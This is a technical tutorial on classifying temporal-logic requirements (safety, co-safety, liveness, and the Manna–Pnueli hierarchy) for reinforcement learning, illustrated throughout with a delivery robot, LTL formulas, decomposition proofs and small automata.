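# Safety, co-safety and liveness specifications in reinforcement learning with temporal logic

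## Agents, traces and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trying actions in an environment and observing the results. Designers usually specify the task with a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and learns to accumulate. They can also specify it with a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events over time. Such a formula can express "never spill the load" or "return to the charging dock again and again". The goal is then to maximize the probability that the formula is true.

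Requirements of this kind differ in whether a finite record of behaviour can confirm or refute them. One spill is enough to violate "never spill", a safety requirement, and one delivery is enough to satisfy "deliver at some time", a co-safety requirement. No finite record can refute a liveness requirement such as "return to the dock again and again". These differences affect which learning methods work and what anyone can justifiably claim about the agent after training.

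The distinction comes from the study of computer programs. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used "safety" for properties which state "that something will not happen" and "liveness" for those which state "that something must happen". These definitions were informal, and Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that rigorous ones followed only in 1984 and 1985. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, took a logic of tenses from the philosophical literature and applied it to any system that evolves in discrete steps, including programs that drive robots. Researchers began using temporal logic objectives in reinforcement learning in the 2010s. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, and Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014),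 in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, estimated the environment's unknown probabilities during learning. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did not need these estimates. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, trained single policies that follow many different formulas in simulated robotics tasks, and raised success rates in their hardest environment from near zero to between 75 and 97 per cent.

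### The environment and the agent

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action these probabilities add up to 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

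The running example is a delivery robot in a building. Its state records its location, what it carries and its remaining charge, and its actions are to move, load and unload. The learner is normally given the states and actions but not P. It has access to a simulator, or the real robot, through two operations that *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes. A reset returns the robot to the initial state, and a step takes an action and returns a next state sampled from P. All the learner's information about the probabilities comes from repeating these two operations.

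A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps the history so far to a probability distribution over actions. A positional, or Markovian, policy uses only the current state. A positional policy is good enough for a discounted reward (defined below), but Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that the best policy for a temporal logic objective in general needs the history. Suppose the robot must deliver a parcel and then return to its starting point. Halfway along the corridor, the right direction depends on whether it has already delivered the parcel, so the policy must remember this if the state does not record it.

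When a policy acts in an MDP, the result is a run: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. A finite run stops at some state and an infinite run never does. The probability that a run begins with a given finite run is a product, with one factor for each choice of action and one for each transition:

π(a₀) · P(s₀, a₀, s₁) · π(a₁) · P(s₁, a₁, s₂) · …

Here π(aᵢ) denotes the probability that the policy picks aᵢ after the history up to that point. If the robot chooses "forward" with probability 0.8 and the move succeeds with probability 0.9, then one successful forward step has probability 0.72, and two in a row have probability 0.72² ≈ 0.52. A standard result of probability theory extends these probabilities in exactly one way to sets of infinite runs. This extension defines "the probability that the robot never spills", which depends on infinitely many steps.

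### Labels and traces

A specification does not mention coordinates or motor currents. It mentions a few facts that are either true or false at each step, the atomic propositions. For the delivery robot there are three:

- spill: the robot is spilling its load
- goal: the robot is handing over the parcel at its destination
- dock: the robot is at its charging dock

A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a set of event detectors. Applying L to every state of a run gives the trace, L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on, which is finite or infinite as the run is. One possible trace of the robot begins

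∅, ∅, {goal}, ∅, {dock}, …

where ∅ marks a step at which none of the three propositions is true. Many different runs share this trace, since the robot could have taken the stairwell or the lift.

A formula can refer to events in the MDP only through labels, as *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) stresses. Any guarantee about a formula is therefore a guarantee about the labels, which may not match what happened. If a spill detector misses coffee on a dark carpet, the trace contains no spill, and an agent can satisfy "never spill" while ruining the carpet.

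### Linear temporal logic

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL) to specify requirements. LTL formulas combine atomic propositions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), along with temporal operators. A formula is true or false of an infinite trace w, where w[0] is the first set of labels and w[j…] is what remains after dropping the first j steps. A proposition p holds on w when p belongs to w[0]. The connectives work as in ordinary logic, and the temporal operators work as follows.

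| Formula | Name | Holds on w when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds on w[1…] |
| φ U ψ | until | for some j ≥ 0, ψ holds on w[j…], and φ holds on w[i…] for every i < j |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds on w[j…] for some j ≥ 0 |
| G φ | always | φ holds on w[j…] for every j ≥ 0 |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds or G φ holds |

X and U suffice to define the other temporal operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never does. Unlike U, the weak until does not require ψ ever to hold. It adds no expressive power but is convenient, and *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023) lists it with X and U as a standard operator. Throughout, the future includes the present, so F goal is true if the robot is delivering at step 0.

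Four formulas about the delivery robot will recur:

- G ¬spill: the robot never spills.
- F goal: the robot delivers at some time.
- (¬spill) U goal: the robot delivers at some time, and does not spill before that.
- G F dock: the robot returns to the dock again and again, without end.

Consider a trace that starts ∅, {spill}, {goal} and then alternates between {dock} and ∅ forever. G ¬spill is false because of step 1, and F goal is true because of step 2. (¬spill) U goal is false because the spill comes before the only delivery, but it is true on the remainder w[2…], which begins with the delivery. G F dock is true because every point on the trace is followed by a later visit to the dock. U constrains only the steps before the delivery, so a robot that spills only during or after the delivery still satisfies (¬spill) U goal. A designer may overlook this, and ruling out such spills requires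 a different formula.

The order of nested operators matters. G F dock is true if the robot visits the dock infinitely often, and it can leave between visits. F G dock is true only if the robot eventually goes to the dock and stays there forever, which would make it useless for deliveries. The second pattern is right for other machines, such as a pendulum that must be swung up and held there. Yang and colleagues express this classic control exercise in LTL as F G up. They express two others, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, as G up and F goal respectively.

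LTL formulas with time bounds get long. "No spill now or at the next step" is ¬spill ∧ X ¬spill, and a hundred steps without a spill take a conjunction of a hundred terms. Other notations express such bounds more briefly. LTLf, a variant for tasks that end, has the same syntax but is interpreted over finite traces.

### Satisfaction probability

A policy in an uncertain environment produces many possible traces, some of which satisfy the formula while others do not. The satisfaction probability of φ under π is the probability of drawing one that does:

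Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[ 1 if the trace satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise ]

where E is the average over the runs that π produces. An optimal policy maximises this number, a convention that runs from the papers of 2014 to *SpecRLBench* (2026), a recent benchmark for learning from specifications.

The quantity inside the average is 0 or 1, so it does not reflect how badly or how quickly a run violates or satisfies a formula. One spill violates G ¬spill exactly as much as a thousand do, and a delivery after a year satisfies F goal as well as one after a minute. Over an infinite horizon, even a small constant risk of a spill at each step reduces the probability of satisfying G ¬spill to 0. A robot that spills with probability 0.001 at every step has this problem, although it gets through 1,000 steps without a spill about 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), which may be acceptable for a day's work.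 A robot can also satisfy a formula with probability 1 even though some possible runs violate it. If the robot waits for a lift that arrives with probability 0.01 at each step, there is a run in which the lift never comes, but that run has probability 0, so the robot still satisfies F goal with probability 1.

### Rewards, and why people write formulas instead

A reward function attaches a number rₜ to what happens at step t. Two ways of adding up an infinite sequence of rewards are common. The discounted reward of a policy is

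J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ], with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. The average reward is the long-run mean per step,

J(π) = lim inf E[ (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t ] as t grows,

where the lim inf (the lowest value to which the mean keeps returning) covers cases in which the mean never settles down.

Neither quantity is a satisfaction probability. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example that fits the delivery robot. The robot can take a shortcut, which leads to the destination with probability 0.5 and to a dead end with probability 0.5. Or it can take the lift, which brings it to the destination with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise leaves it waiting. Once at the destination, the robot stays there and earns a reward of 1 per step.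 The discounted reward is γ / (2(1 − γ)) for the shortcut and εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)) for the lift. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 these come to 4.5 and about 0.74, so the learner takes the shortcut, even though the shortcut satisfies F goal with probability 0.5 and the lift satisfies it with probability 1. Raising γ to 0.999 changes the rewards to about 500 and 908, so the learner takes the lift. But for any fixed γ, the shortcut still earns more if ε is small enough, and the learner does not know ε in advance.

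Average reward ranks the two routes correctly here, at 0.5 and 1, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each visit to the dock and visits at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It satisfies G F dock because it visits the dock infinitely often. However, it makes only 20 visits in the first million steps, and its average reward tends to 0, the same as that of a robot that never docks.

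In practice, people prefer formulas because hand-written rewards are hard to get right. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute this difficulty to confusing two tasks, stating what the agent should accomplish and choosing numbers that will guide it there during learning. For example, suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for a delivery and a penalty for a spill, with γ = 0.95. A quick route delivers at step 5, but one time in ten the robot spills part of the load at step 4; a careful route delivers at step 15 and never spills. With a penalty of 20, the expected discounted reward is about 6.1 for the quick route and 4.6 for the careful one, so the robot learns to take the quick route. The penalty has to exceed about 38 before the robot prefers the careful route, and that threshold depends on the discount factor, the lengths of the routes and the chance of a spill, none of which is part of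 the owner's goal. The formula (¬spill) U goal ranks the careful route first without any tuning, because that route satisfies it with probability 1 and the quick one with probability 0.9. Alur and colleagues add that anyone can check a finished policy against the formula regardless of how the agent learned it, and that the learner can have the formula from the start and exploit its structure, whereas it discovers rewards only by exploring.

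Cloete and colleagues concede that it is often hard to translate a task described in ordinary language into a matching LTL formula. They also note that a signal reporting only the success or failure of the whole task gives an exploring agent very little guidance, so they add a shaped reward to the formula. Training therefore still tends to involve numerical rewards, but the statement of the task no longer depends on them.

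### What a finite observation can settle

An engineer watching the robot sees only a finite prefix of its infinite trace, and the four formulas differ in what the engineer can conclude about them from that prefix.

A single spill permanently violates G ¬spill, because nothing the robot does later can undo it. A finite run without a spill doesn't prove that the formula holds, since the robot may spill at the next step. Conversely, a single delivery permanently satisfies F goal, but a robot that has not delivered after a million steps may still do so.

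The formula (¬spill) U goal is satisfied once the robot delivers without an earlier spill, and violated once it spills before any delivery. If the robot wanders the corridors forever without spilling or delivering, its infinite trace also violates the formula because the delivery never comes, but this cannot be determined from any finite prefix. Replacing U with W changes the verdict only in this case. The trace satisfies (¬spill) W goal, so every violation of the new formula can be detected at the step where it happens.

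All these verdicts depend only on the trace. An observer who also knows the MDP can sometimes conclude more, for instance that a robot in a dead end will never deliver, even though the labels so far allow a later delivery. A learning agent does not know the MDP at first and has to gather information about it from samples.

A finite trace is never enough to determine whether a robot satisfies G F dock, which requires it to dock infinitely often. Even if the robot has docked every night for ten years, or has stayed away that whole time, it could still dock every night from now on or never dock again.

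## Deciding which class a requirement belongs to

The conclusions the engineer could draw about the delivery robot depended on whether later events could still change the outcome. To define the classes exactly, let Σ be the set of possible label sets. A trace is an infinite sequence over Σ, and a property P is a set of traces. A formula expresses the property consisting of all traces on which it holds. A finite sequence u over Σ is a *bad prefix* for P if no infinite continuation of u lies in P, and a *good prefix* if every infinite continuation does.

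- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a bad prefix.
- P is a co-safety property, also called a guarantee property, if every trace in P has a good prefix.
- P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation in P. In other words, P has no bad prefixes.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) introduced this definition of liveness and a definition of safety that differs slightly from one Lamport published the year before.

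G ¬spill is a safety property, because the steps up to and including the first spill form a bad prefix. F goal is a co-safety property, because the steps up to and including the first time the goal is reached form a good prefix. F goal is also a liveness property, because the goal can still be reached after any finite trace.

The formula (¬spill) U goal is also a co-safety property, since a delivery without an earlier spill satisfies it whatever happens afterwards. It is not a liveness property, because the one-step trace {spill} is a bad prefix. It is not a safety property either, because the trace ∅, ∅, ∅, … violates it but has no bad prefix. G F dock has neither good nor bad prefixes, so it is a liveness property but not a co-safety property.

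Alpern and Schneider argued that liveness could not be defined more loosely. If a property has a bad prefix, it forbids that prefix as a "bad thing", so it is at least partly about safety. They also considered stricter definitions, but these excluded requirements they thought should count as liveness, such as "every request eventually receives service".

Under their definition, the conjunction of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property, a consequence to which the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin objected. For example, F G dock and F G ¬dock are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. As long as Σ has at least two elements, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. G ¬spill, for instance, is equivalent to the conjunction of (G ¬spill) ∨ (F G dock) and (G ¬spill) ∨ (F G ¬dock). A designer who combines several liveness requirements therefore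 has to classify the combination as well as its parts. Safety requirements are easier to combine, because the conjunction or disjunction of two safety properties is always a safety property.

Only the property that contains every trace is both a safety and a liveness property. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, and a safety property excludes only traces that have a bad prefix, so a property of both kinds excludes nothing. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) also lists the empty property in its introduction as belonging to both classes. This is a slip, since the empty property contains no continuation of any finite trace and so is not a liveness property.

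### Complements

The complement of P is the set of traces outside P, and negating a formula gives the complement of the property it expresses. A finite trace is a good prefix for P exactly when it is a bad prefix for the complement, because "every continuation lies in P" and "no continuation lies in the complement" mean the same thing. Therefore, P is a co-safety property exactly when its complement is a safety property.

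For example, the negation of F goal is G ¬goal, a safety property. The negation of (¬spill) U goal means that the robot never delivers unless it has spilled at an earlier step. This is also a safety property, because a delivery with no earlier spill violates it.

The complement of a liveness property can be a safety property or another liveness property. For example, the complement of F goal is a safety property, but the complement of G F dock is F G ¬dock, which is a liveness property.

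### A distance between traces

These classes correspond to standard concepts in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and limits. Manna and Pnueli define the distance between two different traces as 2⁻ʲ, where j is the first step at which they differ, so traces that agree for longer are closer together.

Let wₙ be the trace on which the robot delivers at step n and nothing else ever happens. It first differs from the uneventful trace ∅, ∅, ∅, … at step n, so the distance between them is 1/8 for n = 3 and about 0.001 for n = 10. The traces w₁, w₂, w₃, … therefore converge to the uneventful trace, which does not satisfy F goal even though every wₙ does.

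A set is *closed* if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. As the example shows, F goal is not closed, but G ¬spill is. If a limit had a spill at step k, traces close enough to it would match it through step k and so have the same spill. In general, the safety properties are exactly the closed sets.

A set of traces is *open* if, for each member, all traces within some distance of it are also members. A good prefix provides such a distance, since any trace close enough to share the prefix is also a member. The co-safety properties are exactly the open sets. A set is *dense* if it has members arbitrarily close to every trace, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

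After observing n steps of a test run, an engineer knows the robot's trace to within a distance of 2⁻ⁿ. If the trace lies in an open set, a long enough run will prove that it does. But G F dock and its complement are both dense, so however long the run is, some traces consistent with it satisfy G F dock and others violate it.

### Splitting a requirement into safety and liveness

The closure of P, written cl(P), consists of P and all limits of sequences of traces in P. Equivalently, it is the set of traces with no bad prefix for P. P is a safety property if cl(P) = P, and a liveness property if cl(P) contains every trace.

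Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, give a short proof based on the identity

P = cl(P) ∩ (P ∪ cl(P)ᶜ),

where ᶜ denotes the complement. The argument has three steps.

1. cl(P) is a safety property. A trace outside cl(P) has a prefix u that is bad for P. Every other trace that begins with u also has this bad prefix and so lies outside cl(P). Hence u is a bad prefix for cl(P) as well.
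2. P ∪ cl(P)ᶜ is a liveness property. Take any finite trace u. If it has a continuation in P, that continuation lies in the union. If it has none, then u is a bad prefix for P, and all its continuations lie in cl(P)ᶜ.
3. The intersection is P. The part of cl(P) that lies in P is P itself, because cl(P) contains P. The part that lies in cl(P)ᶜ is empty.

Now let P be (¬spill) U goal. Its bad prefixes are the finite traces that contain a spill with no delivery at or before it. A trace has no bad prefix if it has no spills or if a delivery occurs no later than the first spill. These are exactly the traces that satisfy (¬spill) W goal, so that formula is the safety part of P.

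The liveness part P ∪ cl(P)ᶜ excludes only the traces that satisfy (¬spill) W goal but not (¬spill) U goal. On those traces the robot never spills and never delivers. The liveness part is therefore F (spill ∨ goal), "the robot spills or delivers at some time".

A spill satisfies the liveness part, F (spill ∨ goal), but the safety part, (¬spill) W goal, already rules out any spill before the goal. The decomposition is not unique, since (¬spill) W goal and F goal together also give (¬spill) U goal. Alpern and Schneider give this second split for "until", and Tripakis (2019) teaches it to students in *Formal Specification*. The identity gives the strictest possible safety part and the most permissive liveness part. A designer who wants the liveness part to make sense as a task on its own will prefer F goal, because a robot can satisfy F (spill ∨ goal) by dropping its load.

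Sometimes the identity gives the natural split directly. For example, dock ∧ F ¬dock means "the robot starts at the dock and leaves it at some time", which restates one of Manolios and Trefler's examples in robot terms. Its closure is dock and its liveness part is F ¬dock, the two halves of the original formula. Alpern and Schneider (1986) showed in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* that the split also works on automata.

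### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

Many requirements are neither safety nor co-safety properties, and calling them all "liveness" would hide differences that matter for learning. F goal requires one delivery, whereas G F dock requires infinitely many visits to the dock. Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy separates such cases by how many prefixes of a trace must pass a test.

Suppose the test is "the robot is at the dock at the last step of this prefix". If all prefixes must pass, the requirement is G dock. If at least one must pass, it is F dock. If infinitely many must pass, it is G F dock, and if all but finitely many must pass, it is F G dock. Other tests on finite traces give the other members of these four classes, and combining requirements from these classes gives the rest of the hierarchy.

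| Class | Which traces belong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The first H steps decide, for some fixed H | ¬spill ∧ X ¬spill |
| Safety | All prefixes pass a test | G ¬spill |
| Guarantee (co-safety) | At least one prefix passes | F goal |
| Obligation | Combinations of safety and guarantee | G ¬spill ∧ F goal |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many prefixes pass | G F dock |
| Persistence | All but finitely many prefixes pass | F G dock |
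| Reactivity | Combinations of recurrence and persistence | G F goal ∧ F G ¬spill |

"Combinations" here means any use of "and", "or" and "not". The smallest class, "finitary", contains exactly the formulas that are both safety and guarantee properties. The name follows Yang and colleagues, whereas Manna and Pnueli use "finitary" for sets of finite traces.

The classes are nested. Obligation contains safety and guarantee, recurrence and persistence each contain obligation, and reactivity contains everything that LTL can express. Even "never spill" is a recurrence property, because a trace has no spills exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes have no spills. F goal is also a recurrence property, because once the robot has delivered, every longer prefix contains a delivery. Naming the lowest class that contains a requirement is therefore most informative.

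Negating a recurrence property gives a persistence property, and vice versa. Safety and guarantee properties are related in the same way. The obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties.

Liveness is not a level of this hierarchy, since liveness properties can have different lowest classes: guarantee for F goal, recurrence for G F dock and persistence for F G dock. Manna and Pnueli showed that a property in any class other than finitary or safety is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property from its own class. For example, (¬spill) U goal is a guarantee property, and so is its liveness part, F goal.

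Software can find the lowest class automatically. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, part of the documentation for the temporal logic library Spot, demonstrates this on 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. Of these, 37 are safety patterns, 12 recurrence, 2 obligation, 2 reactivity, 1 guarantee and 1 persistence. Each pattern counts once, so the figures do not measure how often engineers use each class.

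### Adding or removing a beginning

Any finite trace can be extended to satisfy a liveness property, but which extensions work may depend on the trace. For example, dock ∨ F goal requires the robot to start at the dock or deliver at some time. A robot that starts at the dock can do anything afterwards, but one that starts elsewhere must eventually deliver. In *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, Sistla (1994) defined three narrower classes by how adding or removing a finite prefix affects whether a trace satisfies the property.

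- P is an *absolute liveness* property if it is non-empty and, for every trace w in P and every finite trace u, the trace uw (u followed by w) is also in P.
- P is *stable* if, for every trace in P, all its suffixes are also in P.
- P is a *fairness* property if it is both stable and an absolute liveness property.

A satisfiable formula φ expresses an absolute liveness property exactly when it is equivalent to F φ, and any formula φ expresses a stable property exactly when it is equivalent to G φ. F goal ("the robot eventually delivers") is an absolute liveness property because F F goal is equivalent to F goal. It is not stable, because a trace with only one delivery no longer satisfies it after that delivery. G ¬spill is stable but not an absolute liveness property, because adding a spill at the start of a satisfying trace violates it. G F dock and F G dock are both stable and absolute liveness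 properties, which makes them fairness properties in this technical sense. The complement of a stable property is an absolute liveness property unless the stable property contains every trace, which leaves the complement empty.

"Every spill is followed by a visit to the dock", G (¬spill ∨ F dock), is easy to misclassify. It is a liveness property, because a visit to the dock can follow any finite trace. It is also stable, but it is not an absolute liveness property, because a trace with no spills or dock visits satisfies it and the same trace with {spill} added at the front does not. Sistla makes this point about requests and allocations of a resource, but later in the same paper wrongly states that the formula passes the test for absolute liveness.

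Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use these classes to choose tasks for an agent that learns continuously without resets. They concentrate on absolute liveness because no early mistake can violate such a requirement. They call these properties "prefix-independent" in their introduction, but their formal definition requires only that a run satisfying the property still satisfies it after a prefix is added. Removing a prefix can make F goal false, so the term strictly fits only fairness properties.

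### A procedure for classifying requirements

For most requirements, it is enough to ask whether a finite trace can refute the requirement whenever it is violated, and whether one can confirm it whenever it is satisfied. A single example does not establish that either holds in every case.

1. List the ways to violate the requirement, and check whether each becomes irreversible at some step. If all do, it is a safety property. If none do, it is a liveness property. If only some do, it is neither.
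2. List the ways to satisfy the requirement, and check whether each becomes certain at some step. If all do, it is a co-safety property. If it is a safety property as well, it is finitary.
3. If it is neither a safety nor a co-safety property, look for the lowest class in the hierarchy. "Again and again" suggests recurrence, and "from some point on, always" suggests persistence. A combination of "never" and "at least once" suggests obligation.

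For the first step, Tripakis similarly advises students to "think of the violating traces". A robot can violate G ¬spill ∧ F goal by spilling, which is irreversible, or by never delivering, which no finite trace can establish. The formula is therefore neither a safety nor a liveness property. It isn't a co-safety property either, because the robot might still spill after any delivery. It combines a safety and a guarantee property, so it is an obligation.

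The table gives the procedure's results for ten formulas. The second column shows how many violating traces have a bad prefix, and the third shows how many satisfying traces have a good prefix.

| Requirement | Refutable violations | Confirmable successes | Lowest class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal ∨ X goal ∨ X X goal | all | all | finitary | safety, co-safety |
| G ¬spill | all | none | safety | stable |
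| (¬spill) W goal | all | some | safety | – |
| F goal | none | all | guarantee | absolute liveness |
| (¬spill) U goal | some | all | guarantee | – |
| G ¬spill ∧ F goal | some | none | obligation | – |
| G (¬spill ∨ F dock) | none | none | recurrence | liveness, stable |
| G F dock | none | none | recurrence | fairness |
| G ¬spill ∧ G F dock | some | none | recurrence | stable |
| F G dock | none | none | persistence | fairness |

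F goal and (¬spill) U goal are both co-safety properties, and a single delivery can satisfy either, but only F goal is a liveness property. A robot that has not yet delivered can still satisfy F goal whatever it has done so far, but if it spills before delivering, for example while exploring, it can never satisfy (¬spill) U goal.

The operators in a formula don't always show its class. Every trace satisfies F goal ∨ G ¬goal, so it is finitary, even though it combines a guarantee formula with a safety formula. For long formulas, it is better to use a tool than to rely on inspection, though deciding the class can still take a lot of computation. Sistla proved that deciding whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Sistla's algorithm for deciding liveness takes time doubly exponential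 in the length of the formula.

Classifying requirements also helps to find missing ones. A specification with only safety requirements often lacks one that makes the system do something. Manna and Pnueli give the example of a specification that forbids two programs from using a resource at the same time but doesn't require that each program eventually gets it. A system that never lets either program use the resource meets this specification, just as a robot that stays parked forever satisfies G ¬spill. Manna and Pnueli suggest using the classes as a checklist and asking, for each one, whether the system needs a requirement of that kind.

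### Deadlines and other uses of "liveness"

Adding a deadline changes the class of a requirement. F goal is a liveness property, but "deliver by step 100" is finitary, because the first 101 label sets (steps 0 to 100) determine whether it is met. The difference matters for learning because Yang and colleagues proved that one standard guarantee after finite training is available only for finitary formulas.

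A deadline that applies repeatedly gives a safety property instead. No finite run can confirm "dock at least once in every 50 consecutive steps", but 50 consecutive steps without docking violate it. This requirement is also stricter than G F dock. A robot that docks at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies G F dock, but it breaks the 50-step rule at step 114 because it last docked at step 64.

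Adding a deadline can change which policy is best. In the earlier example, a robot can take a shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or wait for a lift, which arrives with probability 0.01 at each step. Waiting for the lift satisfies F goal with probability 1. If the lift has only 100 steps to arrive, the probability falls to about 0.63 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), which is still better than the shortcut. With 50 steps it is about 0.39, so the shortcut is better. A designer should therefore add a deadline because the task has one, not just to obtain an easier class.

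Control engineers often use "liveness" in a narrower sense. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) defines the liveness problem as whether a system can ever reach a given set of target states. In temporal logic this is F target, which is both a liveness and a co-safety property, so one visit is enough. A reader who associates liveness with requirements like G F dock, which requires docking infinitely often, could wrongly expect such a method to handle them.

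Wang and colleagues address a problem in evaluating robot arms from recorded attempts, many of which stop at a time limit. Treating each of these as a failure makes a policy look worse than it is, because the arm might have succeeded with more time. Under the formal definitions, F target has no bad prefixes, so a recording that stops before the arm reaches the target does not refute it.

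## Writing the requirement as a formula and an automaton

Before training, a designer has to put the requirement into a form that a learning program can use. This is usually a formula whose operators show its class, and an automaton that reads the trace one label set at a time and records how much of the requirement is still unresolved.

### Formulas that show their class

We can read the class off a formula after moving every negation inwards until it stands directly in front of an atomic proposition. For example, ¬F goal becomes G ¬goal. Moving a negation past U requires another operator, "release". The formula φ R ψ abbreviates ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ) and holds if ψ is true up to and including the first step at which φ is true, or forever if φ is never true. G ψ is the special case "false R ψ", and φ W ψ is equivalent to ψ R (φ ∨ ψ).

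Two fragments of LTL then differ in a single operator:

- Co-safety fragment: φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ
- Safety fragment: φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ R φ

Here p is any atomic proposition. F is available in the co-safety fragment as a case of U, and G and W are available in the safety fragment as cases of R. These are the definitions that Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, take from Sistla. (Their abstract and introduction swap "until" and "release" by mistake.)

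Every formula in the co-safety fragment expresses a co-safety property, because whenever the formula holds, a finite prefix of the trace is enough to confirm it. If φ U ψ holds, then ψ holds at some step j and φ holds at each of the finitely many steps before j. If each of these facts can be confirmed from a finite prefix, the longest of those prefixes is enough to confirm them all. Formulas in the safety fragment are equivalent to negations of co-safety formulas, so they express safety properties.

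Conversely, every safety property that LTL can express has a formula in the safety fragment, and likewise for co-safety. Chang, Manna and Pnueli sketched a proof in 1992 that relies on two translations from other works. Cimatti and colleagues give a self-contained proof and remark that some papers still presented the question as open in 2021.

Both classes have an even simpler normal form if formulas may refer to the past. Let O φ mean "φ holds now or held at some earlier step" and Y φ mean "φ held at the previous step". Every LTL-definable safety property can be written as G α, and every LTL-definable co-safety property as F α, where α uses only past operators. For the delivery robot, (¬spill) W goal becomes G (¬spill ∨ O goal), which means that whenever the robot spills, it has already delivered or is delivering now. The formula (¬spill) U goal becomes F (goal ∧ ¬Y O spill), which means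 that at some step the robot delivers without having spilled earlier.

Checking whether a formula belongs to a fragment takes one pass over the formula. A formula outside both fragments may still express a safety or co-safety property, as F goal ∨ G ¬goal does, but deciding whether it does is harder. Sistla showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete for safety, and the same result holds for co-safety by negating the formula.

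### Automata for bad and good prefixes

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₀, a set of accepting states and a transition function δ. If the automaton is in state q and the next label set is σ, it moves to δ(q, σ). It accepts a finite trace if it is in an accepting state after the last label set.

For short formulas, a designer can build the automaton by hand from the identity

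φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X (φ U ψ)).

Take (¬spill) U goal and read one label set. If it contains goal, the right-hand side is true whatever follows. If it contains spill but not goal, the right-hand side is false. If it contains neither, what remains is the original formula, now applied to the rest of the trace. These three outcomes are the states of the automaton:

| State | Label set contains goal | Contains spill but not goal | Contains neither |
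|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (initial) | done | failed | waiting |
| done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

With "done" as the accepting state, this DFA accepts exactly the good prefixes of (¬spill) U goal. The trace ∅, {goal}, {spill} ends in "done", and ∅, {spill}, {goal} ends in "failed".

The weak until satisfies the same identity with W in place of U, so the same table works for (¬spill) W goal. If "failed" is the accepting state, the DFA accepts exactly the bad prefixes of that safety formula. The two requirements differ only on traces that stay in "waiting" forever. G ¬spill needs only two states, "clean" and "spilled", with no transition from "spilled" back to "clean".

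Tasks with several parts need more states. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that must collect an orange and a blue flag in either order and avoid a yellow one. Their DFA has five states: no flag yet, orange only, blue only, task complete, and a trap for touching the yellow flag too early. They rely on Kupferman and Vardi's 2001 theorem that every formula in the co-safety fragment has a DFA that accepts its good prefixes.

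### What automata can express and LTL cannot

Let "a" mean that a camera takes a picture. Suppose the camera must take one at every even step (0, 2, 4 and so on) and may or may not take one at odd steps. This is a safety property, because an even step without a picture violates it permanently. An automaton with three states, "even", "odd" and "broken", recognises its bad prefixes. A picture leads from "even" to "odd", and a missing picture leads from "even" to "broken". Every label set leads from "odd" back to "even".

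No LTL formula expresses this property. The natural attempt, a ∧ G (¬a ∨ X X a), is too strict. If the camera takes pictures at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, it meets the requirement, but the formula is false because the camera takes a picture at step 1 and not at step 3.

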